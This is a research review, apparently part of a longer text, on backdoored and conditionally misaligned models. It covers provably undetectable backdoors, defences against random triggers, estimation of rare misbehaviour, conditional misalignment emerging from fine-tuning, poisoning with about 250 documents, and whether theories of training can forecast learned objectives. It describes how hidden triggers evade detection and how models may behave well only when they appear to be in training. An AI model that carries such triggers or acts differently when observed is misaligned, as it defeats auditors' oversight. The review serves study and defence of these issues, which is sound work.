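Some planted mechanisms are provably undetectable by any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for assessing loan applications. The model passes all the bank's accuracy tests, but the company can tell any applicant how to get approved by making a tiny change to the application.

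The first of the two main results they prove is about a bank that can run the model but not inspect it. If secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers believe, a dishonest company can add a hidden mechanism to any classifier. The bank then has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.

In the second result, the bank can inspect all the weights and the training data. The result covers two simple kinds of network whose hidden features are random rather than learned. The company uses the agreed data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with the bank's full access, no efficient test can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

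This second result is a very strong example of dependence on microscopic detail. Two networks can have the same architecture, data and training procedure, and differ only in random numbers that appear equally random under every efficient test, yet only one has the hidden mechanism. But someone has to choose those numbers very carefully, and such a mechanism is very unlikely to arise by chance.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for a large class of deep networks. A trainer can alter a network so that only the trainer can feasibly find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. The altered networks have nearly the same probability distribution as honestly trained ones, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. If the distance between the two distributions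 is 0.01 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, no test can identify a network correctly more than 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether a network has such pairs of inputs depends only on its weights. Because the distributions are close, honest networks must have these pairs almost as often as altered ones. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing which inputs form the pairs.

These theorems show that a switch can be undetectable. They are not about objectives, but an objective that depends on a trigger needs some kind of switch. A user may still be able to disable the switch without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the inputs can neutralize a hidden mechanism if the user knows roughly how large the triggering changes to the inputs will be.

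### When rarity helps the defender

Checking one input at a time can be easier than searching a whole model for a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. An attacker chooses a normal function $f$, and a trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random. The attacker produces a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

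If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of success that a defence can guarantee is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$, the defender fails about once in a million games, give or take that constant factor.

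So a rarer trigger is easier to detect in this game, although it is harder to find by random testing. The defender can collect random inputs, label them with the suspect function, and train a new function on them. The sample will rarely include an input on which the suspect function was altered, so the new function will usually give the normal answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and treats an input as a likely trigger if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on it.

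This guarantee may not help with a large network. If $d$ were $10^{11}$, then $d\varepsilon$ would be 100 for the same trigger, and no defence could guarantee doing better than chance. A realistic defender also has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that we can learn efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that nobody can feasibly tell what has changed.

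Sometimes a defender can succeed by examining how a function computes its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and a random input follows any particular path of $k$ questions with probability $2^{-k}$. If the original tree takes $k$ questions to reach its answer on the trigger and the altered tree takes $k^*$, they give different answers on every input that follows both paths. This is at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs, so

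$$2^{-(k+k^*)}\le\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$, the two paths must have at least 30 questions combined, so at least one has 15 or more. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most 3% of random inputs take 15 questions or more. The trigger therefore probably takes a short path in the original tree and a long one in the altered tree. The defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions on its path, without running the tree on any other input.

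These results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues see this as the main flaw in applying them to a model that learned to behave well only when it appears to be in training, because nothing selects that model's trigger at random. Retraining may not help either, because a similar learning process produced the behaviour. They think a defence that recognizes the mechanism behind the behaviour would be more likely to carry over to such a model. Defenders would also have the complete record of training, which they don't have in the game.

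### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A less ambitious goal is to estimate how often a model would misbehave, without identifying the trigger. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would output a particular unlikely next token on random text of a certain kind. The true probabilities, which they measured with more than four billion samples, lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, but the estimation methods could run the model only about 65,000 times.

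One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare output more common and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new sampling scheme, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output, $t$ is the rare token, and the last factor is 1 when the model chooses that token and 0 otherwise.

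Suppose a model misbehaves only when a random nine-digit number consists entirely of sevens, which happens once in a billion inputs. If we instead make each digit a seven half of the time, we get nine sevens once in 512 samples. To correct for this oversampling, we weight each success by $512\times10^{-9}$, so the average is still $10^{-9}$. This approach requires knowing that sevens matter. Wu and Hilton's methods get such information from gradients, which show which changes to the input make the rare output token more likely.

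This works only if inputs near the trigger provide some clue. A function that scrambles its input cryptographically provides none, so nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate, because the function behaves like a random one. Wu and Hilton therefore also looked for methods that don't need to find an input that produces the output.

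Their best method of this kind splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then treats the parts as independent. Suppose the rare output requires each part to take a value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. In 65,000 samples, each part will take its rare value about six or seven times, but the two will probably never do so together. Pairing every observed value of the first part with every observed value of the second gives more than four billion artificial samples, about 40 of which produce the rare output. The estimated probability is therefore about $10^{-8}$, which is correct if the parts are independent. But a mechanism that responds to a trigger might make them take their rare values together, and ordinary samples wouldn't show this.

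In the experiments, importance sampling gave the best estimates on average, followed by splitting activations. Fitting a normal distribution did barely better than always guessing the same number, which is unsurprising because such approximations can be very inaccurate for rare events. The study considered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens are mostly independent of each other, a much simpler problem than estimating whether an agent will carry out a harmful plan. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a method that splits a rare event into stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the whole event has a probability of $10^{-9}$, and researchers can estimate each stage's probability from a modest number of samples. This method would also fail for an event with no intermediate stages.

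Other researchers extrapolate from the riskiest questions in a test set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to reliably predict the highest risk among the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts for use on a much larger scale, assuming that past queries are representative of future ones. That assumption is reasonable for misbehaviour that becomes gradually rarer as it becomes more severe, but past queries contain no evidence of a trigger that nobody has used yet.

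### Does ordinary training produce such objectives?

Researchers planted nearly all of these triggers. Ordinary training may tend not to produce conditional objectives. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century, even giving the number of US states as 38. A model that behaved this way only when asked about birds would have fitted the data equally well. Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning favours the unconditional change because it is simpler.

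Adding normal examples could reverse this. Suppose the conditional version starts out 1,000 times less probable than the unconditional one, and each normal example is half as probable under the unconditional version as under the conditional one. After ten normal examples the two versions are about equally probable, and after twenty the conditional version is about 1,000 times more probable. To fit both kinds of data, the model has to learn when to behave in each way.

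Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with examples of a helpful assistant. The trained models gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when prompted to format its answers as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Similar cues could also bring out misalignment in models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples.

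The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on harmless recipes and a smaller number of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. They did not intend fishing trips to be a trigger, but 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Inoculation prompting, a method meant to prevent misalignment, can create new triggers. Developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction became a trigger, as did harmless instructions of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found unexpected triggers in one of its experiments with this method but no clear new ones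 in another.

Some evidence suggests that a coarse variable can predict how narrow such a trigger will be. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained two models to show four behaviours under various fixed instructions. The further an instruction was from the model's default persona, the more the behaviour was confined to that instruction, and changing this distance changed how widely the behaviour spread. The experiments did not cover triggers that arise gradually over a conversation or from a document.

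Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, but they cite two studies of more realistic training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only in some contexts after a model was trained further on human feedback. In 2026, Murray and colleagues traced unintended behaviours in leading models to differences in format and style between parts of the models' training data. So training can produce conditional behaviour that nobody planned, probably because real training data come from many sources with recognizable styles.

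These cues are common enough for a tester to find once they think to try them. None of these studies found a dangerous objective that arose from ordinary training and had a one-in-a-billion trigger, but their tests would have been very unlikely to include such a rare trigger. Detectors that work on planted triggers might also miss an objective of this kind. The forum post *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a paper claiming that simple probes do not generalize to deception that nobody intended to train.

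## How much about learned objectives can a coarse theory of training predict?

Auditors look for hidden objectives in trained networks. A theory of training could forecast the objective a network will learn earlier, while developers can still change its training data. Researchers disagree about whether a theory built on averages and other coarse quantities could make such forecasts.

### A mechanics of learning

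Simon and colleagues propose a theory called learning mechanics. It treats training as motion through the space of possible weights, with gradients acting as forces. It mainly concerns aggregate statistics such as the loss, and aims for accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees. They hope it will eventually help developers design datasets and give safety work a firmer foundation.

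Part of their case is that some coarse predictions already work. With the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. Theorists found that they could write the learning rate as

$$\eta=\eta_0\cdot(\text{width})^{c}$$

and choose the exponents so that the best $\eta_0$ hardly changes with width. If $c=-1$, for example, a layer ten times wider needs a learning rate one tenth as large. Developers can then tune a small, cheap network and reuse $\eta_0$ for a large one. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and doesn't fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

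Simon and colleagues also cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This is stronger evidence than similar internal representations because the outputs themselves agree.

Theory can't yet predict some other coarse quantities. The loss of large models falls as a power law with more data, and the exponent determines how much the extra data help. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much data removes about 21% of the avoidable loss. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can reliably predict these exponents for realistic models. If theorists can't yet derive the loss curve from the data, they are unlikely to derive a learned objective, which is more complicated.

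Simon and colleagues also concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of circuits to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, with circuits between the other two. None of the ten open problems they expect learning mechanics to solve within a decade is about goals.

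### Weights and gas molecules

Defenders of coarse theories point out that we understand a gas through its pressure and temperature, not by following its molecules. They think the right objects for a theory of networks are probably just as far above individual weights. They also expect some results, such as the order in which an optimizer makes a network learn its features, to hold however intelligent the network is. This answers the objection that large networks contain too many numbers to understand, but it doesn't show that anyone can align a very capable system.

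Critics see this generality as a weakness. A law that holds equally for a network trained on sensible text and one trained on random characters can't explain anything that only sensible text produces, which presumably includes goals.

The criticism that coarse theories of training ignore the data fits theories of the lazy regime, where training hardly changes the features. Defenders reply that mean-field theories, which track the whole distribution of a layer's weights during training, do take the data into account. Critics agree, but point out that these theories use only coarse statistics of the data, such as averages and variances, and so convert one distribution into another without explaining what in the data matters.

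The Hebb student from the two-teacher example supports both sides. With plenty of examples, its weights depend on the data only through the average of input times label. Two datasets with the same average produce the same student, even if one contains photographs and the other noise. But this average is enough to predict the objective. If conflicting examples labelled by the intended teacher $T_1$ make up a quarter of the data, the angle between the student and $T_1$ falls from 45 to 26.6 degrees, and their rate of disagreement on inputs where the teachers conflict falls from 50% to about 30%.

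A theorist can calculate this before training starts, but only after identifying the two teachers. For a language model, nobody knows which statistics of the training text correspond to the share of conflicting examples. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. Critics accept that the physics could extend a good theory of data to networks. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much of the prediction would have to come from the theory of data.

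### From data to structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure and that this structure determines how the network behaves in new situations, so a theory has to explain both steps. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland gives a reason for starting with the data: training the same architecture on different data produces completely different models, while different architectures often learn similar representations if they are trained on the same data.

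Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades. Its main measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. To define it, we take a solution with low loss and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

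A network with one weight $w$ and loss $w^2$ has $\lambda=1/2$. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the range of acceptable weights becomes 100 times narrower. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near its minimum, $\lambda$ is 1/4 and the range becomes only ten times narrower. A low $\lambda$ means many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the weights need not be set as precisely. Under the theory, such solutions are simpler.

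Most of the theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which gives every weight setting a probability based on how well it fits the data. Suppose that one solution is simple ($s$) and another is complex ($c$), with average losses $\ell_s$ and $\ell_c$. After $n$ examples, the learner's preference between them is approximately

$$\ln\frac{p(s)}{p(c)}\approx(\lambda_c-\lambda_s)\ln n-(\ell_s-\ell_c)\,n.$$

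The complex solution's penalty grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the simple solution fits worse, its penalty grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually becomes the larger of the two.

Suppose an unintended objective is simpler by 100 units of $\lambda$ but its loss is 0.001 higher per example. After a million examples, the log odds in its favour are about $+382$, which is overwhelming. They fall to zero at about 1.4 million examples and reach about $-549$ at two million, where the intended objective is overwhelmingly favoured. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training could stop before such a switch, even when enough data would single out the intended behaviour.

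If both objectives fit the data equally well, the second term disappears and the odds are $n^{\lambda_c-\lambda_s}$. More data of the same kind then strengthens the preference for the simpler objective. This may explain CoinRun. If "go right" has the lower coefficient, more levels with the coin at the end won't shift the preference toward the coin, but a few levels with the coin elsewhere create a difference in loss that eventually outweighs the advantage of the lower coefficient. The formula doesn't strictly apply to CoinRun, because it assumes independent examples, while an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a further challenge for this reason.

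The coefficient alone doesn't identify an objective. In the two-teacher example, exchanging $T_1$ and $T_2$ leaves the training data unchanged, so a student at $T_1$ and a student at $T_2$ have the same loss and the same coefficient. The theory correctly predicts that the two are equally likely, but someone who knew only a finished student's loss and coefficient couldn't tell which objective it had.

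### Does real training follow the theory?

Networks don't learn by weighing every possible setting of their weights, as an ideal Bayesian learner would, and Hoogland says this idealization leaves a gap between the theory and actual networks. The researchers derive predictions for the ideal learner and check them against real training.

In one such check, described by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. One solution to this task generalizes and another memorizes. During training, the networks first approached the generalizing solution, which had the lower estimated coefficient, and then moved to the memorizing one. As it received more examples, the ideal learner would also switch its preference from the generalizing solution to the memorizing one. In this case the simpler solution was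 also the one that generalized, so a bias towards simplicity isn't always harmful.

However, Carroll and colleagues already knew both solutions. The coefficient is local, so researchers need a particular set of weights to measure it. Forecasting an objective would require the coefficients of solutions the network hasn't reached. For CoinRun, researchers could use levels that distinguish the two goals to train one agent to seek the coin and another to go right, then estimate both agents' coefficients on the original, ambiguous levels.

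### How strongly would an objective respond to the data?

A second quantity, the susceptibility, measures how a network responds to a change in its data. In a magnet, susceptibility is the change in magnetization per unit of a weak applied field. In a network, the field can correspond to a slight shift in the training mix, such as a little more legal text, and the response is the change in a quantity defined for one part of the network. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses susceptibilities to interpret small language models.

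For the Bayesian learner, the definition leads to a useful formula. Let $A$ be the quantity of interest, $h$ the size of the shift, and $\Delta L$ the amount by which a full shift would change the loss at a given setting of the weights. Then

$$\left.\frac{d\langle A\rangle}{dh}\right|_{h=0}=-n\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,\Delta L),$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the learner's probable weights. The right-hand side depends only on how $A$ and $\Delta L$ vary together under the original data. In principle, researchers can therefore estimate the effect of new data by sampling weights near the current solution, without retraining the network.

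If $A$ described an objective, a developer would want to know the susceptibility of $A$ when choosing data. The Hebb student has a low and fairly steady susceptibility. It turned by only about one degree when 2% of its examples were conflicting.

A system's response to a small influence can change sharply as conditions change. In the simplest theory of magnets, the susceptibility just above the critical temperature $T_c$ is proportional to $1/(T-T_c)$. A magnet 1% above $T_c$ therefore responds ten times as strongly to a weak field as one 10% above it, and the susceptibility diverges at $T_c$. A sharp rise in susceptibility during training might similarly be a sign that a few examples could now determine which objective the network learns. But developers would see the rise only if they measured a quantity that differs between the objectives.

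### Are agents too complicated to predict?

Even a complete theory of training might not predict an agent's behaviour, because that behaviour also depends on the agent's surroundings. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its later states much faster than running the process step by step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a distant year without simulating every day until then, but ecologists often have no such shortcut. Species interact in many ways and create new conditions for one another, and nobody can list in advance all the features of the environment that will matter.

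Some people expect the same of advanced AI agents. They think the most efficient way to find out what an agent will do in an environment is to run it there, and that studying its internals in detail offers no reliable shortcut. If so, only coarse models could make robust predictions about new conditions, and those predictions would cover very little. For example, a model of elections might predict that more people vote during a national crisis, but not how many more. Biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have roughly equal numbers of males and females, but few of their predictions are that precise, and this one concerns a single trait.

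The argument is weaker against forecasts of objectives than against forecasts of exact behaviour, because whether an agent will go for the coin is already a coarse question. Developers can also run a copy of the agent in a simulation before they release it, though only in situations they think to include.

### Predictable patterns in irreducible systems

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether complicated processes can have simple coarse descriptions. They used cellular automata simpler than the Game of Life. Each automaton is a single row of cells that are either on or off, and a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns one of two outcomes to each, so there are $2^8=256$ rules.

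Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of $N$ and used a function $P$ to replace each block with one coarse cell. If $f$ is the detailed rule, they looked for a coarse rule $g$ such that

$$P\big(f^N(x)\big)=g\big(P(x)\big)$$

for every starting arrangement $x$. Running the detailed rule for $N$ steps and then summarizing the result must give exactly the same answer as summarizing first and running the coarse rule once.

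One of their examples is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, which counted as on only if all three of its cells were on. The coarse cells follow a very simple rule, in which a cell stays on only if both its neighbours are on. A solid stretch therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, so a stretch of 30 disappears after 15 steps, whatever surrounds it. Replacing one partly filled block with another can change the detailed pattern over an ever larger area, but it does not change this coarse forecast.

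They found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, though most of those 240 may not be irreducible. The only one they knew to be proven irreducible was rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Their predictable description of it captures only the fact that the block 01010 can appear at the start but never again. They call this trivial, yet many safety guarantees are also claims that something will never happen. However, the rule determines which blocks can never appear after the start, and these may not be the ones people care about.

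A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, contains a less trivial case, an automaton with 14 states per cell that can simulate every other cellular automaton. Its coarse version has four states and only copies each cell from one step to the next, so it captures three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything more complicated. However, the original designers had left part of the automaton's rule table empty, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in.

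So a system can be irreducible in detail and still have aspects that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld also construct an automaton in which every cell has a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, while the digits follow a simple rule of their own. The digits are easy to predict, even though there is no shortcut for predicting the letters. An agent's objective might be like the digits, stable and predictable while the agent's exact words and movements are not. But the digits are predictable only because they don't depend on the letters. If what an agent reads or remembers can change its objective, predicting the objective may also require the details.

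### Will a useful coarse description always exist?

Israeli and Goldenfeld's numerical experiments suggest that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description if the blocks are large enough. They relate this to how little information the rules contain. A table of outcomes for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits, but a short program can generate it from the eight bits of the original rule. A neural network's training procedure may be short too, but its trained weights also depend on an enormous amount of data, so this reason for expecting simplicity at large scales doesn't carry over directly.

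Finding a coarse description can also be very hard. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ ways to assign every possible block of seven cells to on or off. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, developed a search that rules out large groups of these assignments at once. They found 56 new links between a detailed rule and a coarse one, all with blocks of five or six cells and none with blocks of seven. They saw no pattern in which assignments work and left open how to prove that a search has found them all.

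Israeli and Goldenfeld agree with Shalizi and Moore that an observer can choose only among the coarse descriptions that the system allows. So developers may want to forecast a network's honesty, but there may be no valid coarse variable that corresponds to it. The valid variables could be harder to name and less useful.

### What would count as success?

A forecast of a learned objective should concern inputs unlike the training data, because a forecast of behaviour on familiar inputs may predict only the loss. Researchers should also make the forecast for a training recipe they didn't use to fit the theory. A forecast made partway through a run should be more accurate than testing the unfinished network and assuming its behaviour won't change.

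A good test of learning mechanics would be a task where two rules fit the data, such as forming English questions. The theory would have to predict, from the data and the training settings, what share of runs will learn each rule. If it predicts 70% for one rule, then even if that is correct, the share observed in 50 runs will typically differ from 70% by six or seven percentage points. Fifty runs could therefore distinguish the prediction from an even split, but not reliably from 60%.

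Singular learning theory would have to predict which of two objectives a network will learn and roughly how much data would make it switch. It should also predict how a small change in the training mix would alter the outcome. People who study circuits could try to predict the final objective from mechanisms in a partly trained network. A coarse model of agents and environments might only have to predict which way behaviour will change, such as whether an agent will ask for help more often when mistakes have worse consequences.

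Simple solved models already pass the first kind of test, since we can calculate the Hebb student's objective before training. For realistic networks, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that we don't yet understand how changes in data lead to changes in behaviour, which is the link they want to use for forecasts. Carroll and colleagues' experiment supports the predicted order of two known solutions, but it didn't forecast an unknown objective.

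Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of very different sizes, which may be the closest practical success. Developers could use that number to forecast what a similar model will learn. But the number came from experiments, not a theory of training, and the researchers chose the behaviour themselves.
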